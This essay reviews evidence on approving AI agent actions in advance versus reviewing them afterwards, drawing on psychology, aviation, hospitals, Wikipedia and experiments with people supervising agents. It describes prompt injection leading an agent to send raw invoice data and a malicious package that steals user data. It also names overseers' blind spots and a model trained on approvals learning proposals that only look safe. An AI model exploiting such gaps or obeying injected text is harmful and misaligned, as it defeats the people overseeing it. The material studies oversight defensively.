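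People who did premortems on their own goals were less overconfident but did no more to improve their results than people in comparison groups. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, in which a total of 2,345 participants predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems also led people to blame the imagined failure more on bad luck or the weather than on their own skill or effort.

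A permission prompt could use the same idea by asking the user to suppose that the command has just destroyed something important and to name what was lost. The torpedo study suggests that this might help people who know the system well. But it would take longer than clicking yes, and a user who answers dozens of prompts an hour would probably stop doing it properly.

### Missing errors when they are rare

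Someone inspecting an actual result may still overlook an error. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered images for tools. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, or prevalence effect. Cox (2026) explains in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that rarity typically reduces false alarms as well as correct detections, which suggests that people raise their threshold for deciding that a target is present. They also stop searching sooner.

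Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, studied specialists reading mammograms in their normal clinical work, where cancer is rare. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers there, but only 12% of the same cancers in a test where cancer was common, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The images were the same, so the cancers were visible in both settings.

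The effect can be even larger when a particular kind of error is very rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted those 30 items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. A reviewer of an agent's work may likewise catch familiar mistakes but often miss a type that has never come up before.

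Telling people to look harder does not reliably fix this. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list remedies that failed in earlier experiments, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback on which parts of the image people had not looked at. Adding a second person reduced the effect in one study but not in another. The failure of the forced delay is discouraging for designers of permission prompts, who might hope that a few seconds' wait would make users read more carefully.

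Planting known errors worked better. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. The students found more of the real targets when the experimenters added displays that contained a T and told them afterwards where it was. They also found more after a block of practice in which half the displays had a T. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, so the students had become better at detecting the T and were not just saying "yes" more often. This replicated and extended an earlier result by Wolfe's group.

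But when students had to look for both Ts and Os, planting mostly one letter helped them find mainly that letter. Airports already add images of guns and explosives to X-rays of luggage to train and monitor screeners. The designer of an AI agent could similarly mix known bad commands into the ones a user reviews. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that the planted commands would have to resemble the real errors, so the designer would need to predict what those would look like.

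The prevalence effect applies both to approvers and to reviewers who routinely check results, because most of what they see is harmless. But when a colleague complains that something has broken, the reviewer knows that an error almost certainly exists, and searches under conditions more like the test than the clinic. An approver never gets this kind of warning, because the action hasn't happened yet.

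### Long sessions and second looks

People also get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch for them. Norman Mackworth studied this in the 1940s because of concern that wartime radar operators were missing submarines. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and had to report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more after the first half-hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and it is one reason to expect approval fatigue even in conscientious users.

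Wandering attention may explain much of the prevalence effect too. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people each complete 1,420 searches for a T, which appeared in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, participants said whether they had been thinking about the task. Those whose minds had wandered were less accurate, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. If this is right, teaching people that errors are serious is not enough, because their minds can still wander. But the evidence depends on people's own reports of their attention, and the study did not experimentally control when minds wandered.

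When people miss things through lapses of attention, a second look should help. Wolfe and Choi (2025) report in *Error-prone states in visual search* that searchers miss 5–10% of Ts among Ls even when the Ts are plainly visible. They cite earlier work in which these errors were largely random, so missing a target once tended not to change the chance of missing it again in the same display. Some misses also happen because people respond too quickly, and they can catch these if they are allowed to take back their last answer.

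Other errors are hard to see every time someone looks. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people searched the same displays twice. Displays that mixed easy and hard targets led to a miss on both searches 17.8% of the time, compared with 4.8% for displays with only easy targets. The earlier calculation for approval combined with a veto assumed that misses are independent, which is reasonable if the approver was distracted but not if the error itself is hard to see.

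Finding a mistake in a document or program usually requires understanding as well as attention. Proofreaders are more likely to overlook a typing error that forms another word, such as "form" for "from", than one that produces nonsense. In a 1999 experiment by Raymond Panko, students inspecting a spreadsheet with planted errors found roughly 60% of them working alone and about 80% in groups of three. The students had the finished spreadsheet and knew they were looking for errors, so they had more warning than most reviewers.

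### What knowing the outcome does to judgement

Seeing the result gives a reviewer information that an approver lacks, but it also distorts the reviewer's opinion of the action. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave people descriptions of events that could have ended in several ways, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who were also told an ending rated it as more likely and changed their minds about which details mattered, whether or not that ending was true. In further experiments, people who were told the ending overestimated what they would have known without it and what other people had known, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias.

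Fischhoff and Beyth attribute hindsight bias to people's efforts to make sense of the past. People notice the facts that fit an outcome and arrange them into a coherent story, which makes the outcome look inevitable. Jieying Chen, Gilad Feldman and colleagues repeated one of Fischhoff's experiments in 2021 and again found the bias. Researchers have long suspected that hindsight also makes people overconfident in their next judgements, but Silverstein (2025), in *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence*, knew of no empirical evidence for this when starting the research.

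A reviewer with hindsight bias can still restore a deleted branch, but is a poor judge of whether the approver should have seen the problem coming. After the colleague returns from holiday, the delete command looks obviously dangerous, and the person who approved it looks careless. Hindsight bias could therefore turn a human overseer into the "liability sponge" in Fink's analysis of the EU AI Act. People who read about an accident will also tend to overestimate how many such errors approval in advance would have prevented.

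A related error is outcome bias, judging the quality of a decision by how it turned out. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988. In one of their cases, a physician decides to operate on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. Participants rated the decision more favourably if the man survived than if he died, although the physician had the same information in both versions. A 2023 replication by Sriraj Aiyer, Feldman and colleagues found the same bias.

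Judging a decision by its outcome can be reasonable when the reviewer doesn't know what the agent knew, because a bad result is then some evidence that the agent overlooked something. That reason didn't apply to Baron and Hershey's participants, who knew everything relevant that the physician knew.

A good result is the greater danger for oversight. Suppose an agent deletes branches without checking whether anyone is using them, and this destroys needed work one time in ten. In nine reviews out of ten, the reviewer will find a tidy repository and no complaints. If the reviewer only has to decide whether to undo the deletion, leaving it alone is correct in those nine cases. But the reviewer may also be deciding whether to let the agent keep working this way, and over ten such deletions the chance of at least one loss is 65%. An approver who saw the command beforehand could have objected the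 first time. The approver would have had to notice the missing check, but would not have seen a good result that made the check seem unnecessary.

### Is an error easier to spot than to predict?

The psychological evidence supports this only for errors that leave a trace the reviewer can recognise. A reviewer can see that an email went to the wrong person without having to predict it. But when a program runs without an error message and calculates the wrong total, the result gives the reviewer little more information than the code did, and may create false confidence. Reviewers can also miss an obvious trace if they expect to find nothing, as happened with the mammograms.

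A software engineering experiment comes closest to comparing the two on the same material. In 1987, Victor Basili and Richard Selby had 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students look for faults in small programs. They sometimes read the code without running it, and sometimes ran it on test cases and examined the results. The professionals found more faults by reading than by running the programs. Patil and colleagues' comparison with tasting a cake would suggest the opposite.

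The result is not conclusive, because the readers used a slow, systematic method that few people would apply to a permission prompt. The testers saw only what the program did on the inputs they chose, not its effects on real users. Fischhoff's experiments did keep the material the same and vary only whether people knew the ending, but they measured how likely the ending seemed, not whether anyone found an error.

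A direct comparison would show some people a proposed action and others its result, give both groups the same amount of time, and count false alarms as well as errors caught. It would include errors with obvious consequences and errors with hidden ones, and keep both as rare as they are in practice. None of these experiments did all of that. Until one does, the assumption that reviewers catch more errors than approvers is plausible for obvious errors, such as a deleted file or a misdirected message, but unproven for faults that nobody can see without understanding the work.

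## Comparisons from aviation, hospitals and open collaboration

Airlines, hospitals and volunteer projects such as Wikipedia have long used both approval in advance and vetoes afterwards. The studies in this section looked at pilots, pharmacists and programmers making the kinds of decisions they make at work, so the tasks were closer to real oversight than searching for letters on a screen. However, most of the studies measured the overall results of the work, and few counted how many errors the overseers caught.

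### Consent and exception in the cockpit

Aviation researchers call approval in advance "management by consent". The automation proposes an action and waits for the pilot to agree. Under "management by exception", the automation acts unless the pilot overrides it. The second term comes from business. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, quote Frederick Taylor's 1911 advice that a manager should read only summaries in which an assistant has already marked the unusually good and bad results. In the 1970s, engineers began using computers to do the assistant's job.

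Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots about these two strategies and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred consent, most often because they wanted control. Their preferences shifted towards exception when time was short, the workload was high or the task was not critical. The shift makes sense for non-critical tasks, since approving an unimportant action can take more effort than it saves. Time pressure and high workload are worse reasons to let the automation act alone, since according to Olson's *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (2001), they are among the conditions in which most breakdowns between pilots and automation occur. In the survey, 78.2% of the pilots said that automation had surprised them at some point.

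The survey recorded only what pilots wanted. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested how well they did with it, using 30 Boeing 757 pilots who each flew eight descents in a simulator. Air traffic control sent them clearances (instructions such as a new altitude or route), and the pilots decided whether to let the automation carry them out. Every descent contained a conflict. In some, the clearance contained incompatible goals, and in others the automation would have carried out the clearance incorrectly.

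The pilots often failed to notice the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so let the action go ahead. They did particularly badly when the fault lay in how the automation carried out the clearance, and most often missed such faults when the automation did more than they expected.

Olson gives an example of automation doing more than expected. When a pilot enters a different landing runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude restrictions for the descent. The designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing from the opposite direction, which makes the old restrictions useless. But air traffic control sometimes moves an aircraft to a parallel runway, where the restrictions still apply, and pilots often don't notice the deletion. Pilots tend to check that the automation has done what they asked, so they may not check for other changes. Similarly, a programmer who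 wants to delete local branches may confirm that the agent's command does so without noticing that it also deletes branches on the shared server.

Olson also reports results from a 1999 simulator study. Nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the screen with the information they needed still missed the error, because the screen was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. Other pilots, whose software loaded each clearance automatically, were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above their current one. When the aircraft then climbed, they reacted late or tried to fix an autopilot that was working properly. They could see that something was wrong, but they had lost track of their altitude and could not identify the cause.

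More flying experience did not always help. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on their current type of aircraft were the least likely to notice inappropriate behaviour by the automation. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their training and had not yet learned enough from experience to make up for it. A second pilot catches relatively few errors because both crew members understand the situation in much the same way, which is the problem of shared misses from the cost model.

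Olson and Sarter tested only consent, so their study shows that it can fail but not that exception would have worked better. The study also probably makes pilots look more alert than they are on an ordinary flight. Every descent in the simulator had something wrong with it, while most real clearances are fine, and people miss more errors when errors are rare. But Olson and Sarter attribute part of the problem to poor feedback from the automation, which designers can improve.

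### Too early or too late in air traffic control

Dekker and Woods studied management by exception in an air traffic control system that did not exist yet. In the 1990s, aviation planners proposed to let aircraft choose their own routes and keep their own distance from each other. Controllers would stop directing every flight and step in only when something exceptional happened.

To find out what this job would be like, Dekker and Woods gathered four working controllers, a pilot and an airline dispatcher around a picture of a future radar display. The participants had studied mock pages from future rulebooks. In the incident the paper describes most fully, two streams of traffic are crossing when one aircraft loses its radio. Its crew had just reported starting to climb, and its altitude equipment may have failed too. Nobody knows how high the aircraft is, or whether it will continue to its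 home airport or land at the nearest suitable one.

One controller wanted to take charge of all the incoming aircraft at once and keep them five miles apart. The others objected that this would be a "mad scramble" and might space the traffic twice as widely as necessary. They considered having every pilot announce each manoeuvre in advance, but a busy controller could not have listened to them all. Taking charge of only the nearest aircraft would have mixed controlled and uncontrolled traffic, which could make a collision more likely. A general warning would have been little use because they could not say where the silent aircraft was going. In the end, one controller asked whether they had to do anything, and another pointed out that the pilots would see the aircraft better on their own displays.

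Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. A controller who steps in early has little evidence to justify the disruption, and has to restrict many aircraft because it is not yet clear which are in danger. Waiting provides better evidence, but by then there may be time to instruct only a few aircraft, and the situation may already be deteriorating. In the cost model, there may be no moment at which *b* and *r* are both high enough for a veto to work.

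Olson's account of a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, shows how short that time can be. The crew meant to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo but entered only "R", which the flight computer matched to a different beacon about 100 miles away. The aircraft turned almost completely around while descending among mountains. The crew noticed within about a minute, but the aircraft still hit the ground.

Dekker and Woods argue that an alarm that signals when the controller should step in only moves the problem into the machine, because somebody has to set its threshold, which is typically too low or too high. They prefer automation that continuously reports how hard it is working to stay on target, so that the human can start asking questions before anything has failed. A coding agent could similarly report that it has tried the same repair three times, or that it is guessing which files belong to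 the user.

Practice may not solve the problem either. After a narrow escape, a controller is likely to start stepping in earlier. But stepping in early prevents anyone from finding out whether the danger was real, so the controller may gradually come to see these interventions as unnecessary and go back to waiting.

This evidence comes from a small group of people discussing a still picture with no time limit. It shows why managing by exception is hard, but not how often controllers would fail at it. Dekker and Woods found the same trade-offs in other invented incidents, including thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure. They also cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors often let faults get worse. The supervisors could not see what the automation was doing and did not know how intervening would affect its attempts to correct the fault.

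### Antibiotics before and after the prescription

Hospitals provide the most direct comparison, because several have used both forms of oversight for the same kind of decision. Overuse of antibiotics encourages resistant bacteria, so many hospitals have a team that oversees prescribing. Under prior authorization, the doctor needs the team's approval before the patient can receive certain drugs. Under post-prescription review, treatment starts immediately and the team reviews the case, often after two or three days. It may then advise the doctor to change or stop the drug.

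This later review is weaker than a veto because, as *Guidelines for Antibiotic Prescription in Intensive Care Unit* points out, doctors may ignore the advice. The same guidelines warn that prior authorization can delay treatment, which matters when a patient has a dangerous infection. Reviewers who wait also know more. The first prescription is often an informed guess, because a laboratory usually needs a day or more to grow and identify the bacteria in a patient's sample.

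Pranita Tamma and colleagues compared the schemes at Johns Hopkins Hospital between September 2013 and June 2014, according to Healio (2016). Two medical teams worked under approval and two under later review for four months, then swapped for another four. About 2,700 patients were admitted under each scheme, and just over a quarter of them received antibiotics. Antibiotic use fell under later review and stayed roughly level under approval, whichever scheme a team had first.

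The trial also measured how often treatment broke the hospital's guidelines, as judged by at least two infectious-disease clinicians:

| Patients whose treatment broke the guidelines | Day 1 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | 34% | 41% |
| Review afterwards | 57% | 36% |

Approval in advance led to better first prescriptions, but the advantage had disappeared by the third day, probably because new test results had made some of the approved treatments inappropriate. Later review allowed more poor first prescriptions but corrected many of them.

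Mehta, Haynes and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of Prior Authorization and Prospective Audit with Feedback for Antimicrobial Stewardship*, found that later review did worse than approval in advance. In June 2009, the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania stopped requiring approval for three common antibiotics and instead had reviewers check the patients who were taking them. Mehta and colleagues compared the two years before the change with the two years after it, covering 55,336 patients. They measured days of therapy, counting each day a patient took one drug as one.

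*Prior Authorization versus Prospective Audit with Provider Feedback* (Jenkins, 2015) reports that use of the main group of broad-spectrum drugs fell each month by 4 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days before the change and rose by 0.8 a month afterwards. Total antibiotic use had been falling by 9.75 a month, but this trend shifted upward by 9.65, which suggests that total use levelled off. Patients also stayed in hospital longer.

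The results differ partly because later review covered different prescriptions in the two studies. In Pennsylvania, reviewers checked only three drugs, and only on weekdays. The hospital had previously required approval to start these drugs, so switching to later review removed a barrier. The Johns Hopkins trial included patients who were prescribed any antibiotic. NEJM Journal Watch notes that approval generally applies only to specific drugs, whereas later review can apply to all of them. Later review at Johns Hopkins could therefore reduce the use of antibiotics that would not have required approval.

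The studies also differ in design. Anything else that changed at the Pennsylvania hospital around 2009 could have affected the result, and Jenkins points out that the use of antifungal drugs also rose, even though these drugs needed approval throughout. Other broad-spectrum antibiotics that still needed approval showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that the switch was at least partly responsible. At Johns Hopkins, different teams worked under the two schemes at the same time, so a hospital-wide change should have affected both. But there were only four teams, and four months may be too short for doctors to change their habits.

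The two studies also used the total amount of antibiotics as their main measure. Approval mostly affects whether a patient starts a drug, while later review mostly affects how long the patient stays on it. Either scheme can therefore come out ahead on total use, depending on which of these was the bigger problem in that hospital. Jenkins argues that the schemes complement each other and that combining them might be best, if a hospital can afford both.

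### The same pharmacists at two moments

Anderson, Watson and colleagues (2019), in *Feasibility of Core Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions in Community Hospitals*, planned a similar comparison at four hospitals in North Carolina. The hospitals refused to require approval before the first dose because their leaders believed doctors would not accept it. The study therefore compared an early review, after the first dose, with a later one at about 72 hours. Each hospital used each scheme for six months. Three kept the same pharmacist on the reviews throughout, while the fourth went from one pharmacist to four.

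The pharmacists judged 20.4% of prescriptions inappropriate at the early review, when they had laboratory cultures for 27.7% of patients, and 41.0% at the later one, when they had cultures for 52.8%. Some of these prescriptions were not errors when the doctor wrote them, because a drug that was a sensible precaution on the first day can become unnecessary when the culture comes back negative. The increase therefore does not show that waiting doubled the share of errors the pharmacists caught. Nobody else checked their judgements.

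Doctors were less willing to follow the later advice, accepting all of it in 53.5% of cases, compared with 64.1% after the early review. An earlier study of several hospitals, described in Relias Media's *Post-script review, feedback curtails antibiotic use*, found that doctors were much more willing to change a drug than to stop it, perhaps because they feared an undetected infection. Reviewers who object to something already under way therefore need to be persuasive as well as right, unless they can reverse it themselves.

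Even so, later review seems to have reduced antibiotic use more. With later review, use was about 4% lower than in the same months of the previous year, while early review made no clear difference. Anderson and colleagues caution that they designed the study to test whether the schemes were practical, and that it was too small to measure their effects well.

Of the 80 doctors who answered the question, 25 said they had at least once avoided the check by choosing a drug outside the study, because they did not want to deal with the pharmacist. They did this under both schemes. A hospital that counted only the prescriptions it checked would have missed these cases.

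### Open-source code and Wikipedia edits

Programmers on open-source projects "commit" a change when they add it to the shared code. Rigby, German and Storey (2008), in *Open source software peer review practices*, studied the project behind the Apache web server, which uses two kinds of review. Under review-then-commit, other developers have to accept a change before it goes in. Under commit-then-review, a trusted developer adds the change first and the core developers are expected to check it afterwards. Any core developer can veto a change, which keeps it out of the shared code or removes it if it has already been added.

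Apache also has a procedure in between. A core developer posts a change and asks for comments by a deadline, and if nobody replies, the project treats the silence as approval. This is a veto window, like the one for "delegated" vessels in the British code of practice.

Rigby, German and colleagues (2014), in *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, extended the work to five more large projects and read the review policies of 25. Commit-then-review was less common; nine projects allowed it, and all nine also used review-then-commit. Some projects, including Mozilla, required two reviewers for every change, even when a core developer had written it.

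Conditions at Apache suited a veto unusually well. Changes had to be small and complete, reviewers usually responded within hours, and version control made it easy to remove a bad change. The reviewers were also experts who chose to review code they knew.

We cannot tell from these records which kind of review catches more errors. Only trusted developers may commit before review, so their changes probably contained fewer errors to begin with. Rigby and colleagues also excluded contributions that received no reply, because they could not treat them as reviewed. The study therefore does not measure how often a change went into the code without anyone reading it, which is the main danger of commit-then-review.

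Wikipedia normally relies on vetoes, since an edit appears immediately and other users can reverse it. In 2008 the German edition introduced FlaggedRevs, software that holds back edits by untrusted users until a trusted volunteer approves them. Readers see the last approved version in the meantime. Only registered users can earn trust, which on German Wikipedia requires at least 300 edits, with comments on at least 30.

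In *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022) compared 17 Wikipedia language editions in the year before and the year after each one adopted prepublication moderation. They measured changes in standard deviations so that small editions counted as much as large ones. The number of bad edits that readers could see fell by 1.27 standard deviations overall, and by 1.78 for edits by users without accounts. The study counted an edit as bad if someone later reversed it, so a hoax that nobody caught would count as good.

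This large effect is almost built into the system, because unapproved edits are not visible. It still matters, because restoring an old version of a page is easy but does nothing for people who have already read and believed the false one. In the cost model, *r* is close to one for the page and much lower for its readers.

Tran and colleagues had also expected editors to become more careful once they knew that someone would check their work, but the share of edits that others reversed did not clearly change. This may be partly because FlaggedRevs doesn't tell editors whether reviewers accepted or rejected their edits, which gives editors little chance to learn from the reviews.

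Critics of the system feared that waiting for approval would drive people away. Users without accounts made fewer edits, by about 0.6 standard deviations, but registered users showed no clear immediate drop. Newcomers became very slightly less likely to return. The study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it rules out a large drop in participation but not a modest one.

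How long edits waited for approval depended heavily on the number of reviewers. German Wikipedia had 19,994 users who could approve edits, and edits from people without accounts waited a median of two hours. Russian Wikipedia had 2,422 such users, and the median wait was more than 13 days, which for a page about a current event is not much different from a refusal.

FlaggedRevs did not spread to most of Wikipedia, despite these results. The Wikimedia Foundation stopped new installations in April 2017 because of technical problems and the staff time the system needed. *Challenges in Restructuring Community-based Moderation* (2024) describes how its popularity rose and declined unevenly across the editions that adopted it.

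### How far the comparisons apply to AI

The hospital studies are the most useful for AI oversight because similar reviewers judged similar decisions under both schemes. At Johns Hopkins, approval improved the first decision, and later review used information that did not exist when the doctor made that decision. A user could apply both checks to an AI agent tidying a repository by approving the first few deletions, then looking at their effects before the agent continues.

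An organisation can also use different schemes for different people. Apache and Wikipedia make newcomers wait for approval but let people with a good record act without waiting. Developers could treat agents in the same way, but an agent's record may be less informative than a person's. A developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and the new one may make different mistakes. In an afternoon, an agent could also make the 300 edits that German Wikipedia requires, before anyone has discovered what was wrong with them.

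Hospitals' practice of reviewing a treatment after it has started is harder to copy for AI agents because agents act faster. At a 72-hour review, a patient has received a few days of a drug, and the doctor can still stop it. An agent that took one action a minute would have taken 4,320 actions in that time, many of them dependent on earlier ones. An equivalent review of the agent would have to come within minutes, when the reviewer might know no more than someone approving the action in advance.

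The hospital reviewers also had far less to read than people overseeing AI agents. In Anderson and colleagues' study, pharmacists at four hospitals reviewed 2,692 cases in a year, or about 13 a week at each hospital, and these were fewer than a third of the cases that qualified. A busy agent can produce 13 permission prompts in a few minutes. In *Thinking Beyond the “Core” Antibiotic Stewardship Interventions*, Jenkins and Tamma (2021) object that both schemes make reviewers responsible for good prescribing, which should be the doctor's job. The same argument applies to agents, since reviewers who cannot keep up need an agent that makes fewer errors.

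Developers can train an AI model on its reviewers' decisions, a practice with no close equivalent in these fields. An error that reviewers repeatedly approve may then become more common, whereas the flight computer that deleted altitude restrictions followed a fixed rule that pilots could learn. Training can also favour proposals that merely look safe. The nearest comparison is the doctors who switched drugs just to avoid a conversation with the pharmacist. A model rewarded for every approval would be under much stronger pressure to find proposals that get past the reviewer.

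## Experiments with people supervising AI agents

In these experiments, people supervised AI agents doing jobs such as coding, paying bills and finding information. The researchers knew which of the agents' plans, commands or results were wrong, so they could count how many of these errors the supervisors caught. Few of the hospital and aviation studies did this.

### One dangerous command among many

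Anthropic ran the largest of these experiments before making auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. They worked in a test environment and answered the agent's permission prompts. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

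The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic published the totals and the numbers of commands that only the testers or only the check objected to. The remaining counts are calculated by subtraction. The results suggest that a human approver would add little to the check. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If their misses had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, but they caught 6. This is the problem of shared misses shown by the cost model. Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943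 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

Testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more other prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. This is the clearest experimental evidence of approval fatigue in people supervising agents, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different testers. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

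In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of 21 commercial and open-source agent systems ask for approval while the agent works, and that one request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts. Many systems let users click "always allow" to reduce interruptions, but this gradually widens what the agent may do without asking.

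However, fatigue cannot be the main reason for the low refusal rate, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They had little reason to be cautious, because the code was not theirs and they would have lost nothing if the test environment had been destroyed, whereas each refusal could have slowed them down. Developers working on their own projects might refuse more dangerous commands. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

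Anthropic did not publish how often the testers refused harmless commands, so we cannot tell whether they had low sensitivity or a high threshold for objecting. In everyday use, people refuse about 3% of permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, their *d*′ was about 0.8, compared with 1.9 for the hypothetical approver in the cost model. If 70% of the damage could be undone, a reviewer who caught only 20% of the errors afterwards would avert slightly more harm than an approver who caught 13.6% in advance.

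But the experiment compared a person with a machine, both judging the command before it would have run, so it did not test such a reviewer. It was also a company's test of its own product, published to explain a change to that product. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that constantly asking people for confirmation does not produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the check still missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting attacks.

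### What the permission prompt leaves out

Anthropic's testers could have recognised the danger from the command itself. Other harmful actions look harmless unless the overseer knows what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Malicious instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so most people would probably approve it.

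Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the proposed actions broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt contained | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
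| The details, the user's instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Hossain and colleagues call the last version consequence-oriented approval. In the invoice example, the volunteer sees a statement that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and is about to send it to the auditor, with links to the supporting steps. The volunteer still has to decide whether the action breaks the user's instructions.

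Volunteers with more information refused a few more harmless actions, but this extra caution explains at most part of the improvement. They also became better at telling safe actions from unsafe ones, with *d*′ rising from about 1.3 with the short description to about 1.8 with the consequence-oriented prompt. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Arranging the same facts around the consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but after statistical adjustment the effect could have been anything from 19.7 percentage points fewer to 3.8 points more. This arrangement made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such actions with either the log or the consequence-oriented prompt.

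The better prompts also took longer to answer. At these speeds, 50 prompts would take about 14 minutes with short descriptions and 28 minutes with consequence-oriented ones. A tired user might not keep reading for 28 minutes, especially if nearly every request was harmless. Hossain and colleagues suggest that future studies vary how rare the violations are.

A prompt also cannot show a danger that the software has not recorded. Willison describes a malicious package with instructions for the agent to download model files before running the tests. The command looks routine, but it runs a program that steals the user's data. Someone would have to inspect that program to see the danger, because a fuller history of the agent's steps would not reveal it.

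### Setting rules in advance

If people answer prompts badly, they could instead decide once, before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people without professional software backgrounds. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, and a second had an AI model review the actions. The third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

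The rules gave the weakest protection, blocking about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with roughly 60% for individual approval and 54% for the AI reviewer. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they usually said yes. Participants approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group.

The group with rules answered 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but approved more of the excessive actions. Fewer prompts did not make people more careful, although 18 may be too few to cause much fatigue. People also did not reliably spend less time in total once Yan included the time they took to set the rules.

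Yan's participants did far better at individual approval than Anthropic's testers, and slightly better than the AI reviewer. The prevalence effect may explain some of this. More than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were excessive, and half of those in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were unsafe. Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a session. But the experiments used different people, tasks and prompts, so we cannot say how much of the gap is due to how rare the dangerous commands were.

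### Approving a plan

An agent can also show its whole plan before it starts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent for six jobs, including exchanging currency, setting alarms and planning a trip to Japan. Depending on their assigned group, people could edit the plan, supervise the individual actions, do both or do neither. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, already an old model, and carried out the jobs in a simulation.

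Editing sometimes repaired a weak plan. In the currency job, the user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars. The plan put both transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it left one out. Nobody got the right result from the original plan. Among people who could edit it, only 10% succeeded if the agent then worked alone, and 13% if they also supervised its actions.

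Editing also damaged good plans. The original plan for setting the alarms was perfect, and the agent carried it out correctly in 95% of cases when nobody intervened. When people could edit the plan and the agent then worked alone, the success rate fell to 75%. Newer models probably write fewer flawed plans, so users would more often risk damaging a plan that needed no repair.

The participants were also poor judges of whether a plan needed changing. He and colleagues asked all of them, including those who could not edit the plans, whether they trusted each plan to produce the correct outcome. Averaged over the jobs, people who could not edit distrusted the three flawed plans about 13% of the time. They distrusted the three perfect plans equally often, so their *d*′ was about zero. This result somewhat exaggerates how poorly they judged the plans, because a flawed plan did not always lead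 to a wrong result. When the agent worked alone from a plan that He and colleagues had rated as flawed, it paid the credit card bill correctly in 78% of cases.

People who approve a plan cannot catch errors that the agent makes later, when it carries the plan out. The plan for the trip to Japan was perfect, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the user's request. It got the trip right in no more than 6% of cases when it carried out the plan alone, and in 22–23% when people supervised its actions. Across all the jobs, 235 of the 717 cases with a top-rated plan ended in a wrong result. In nearly all of these, the agent either filled in a detail of an action incorrectly or failed to produce a valid action.

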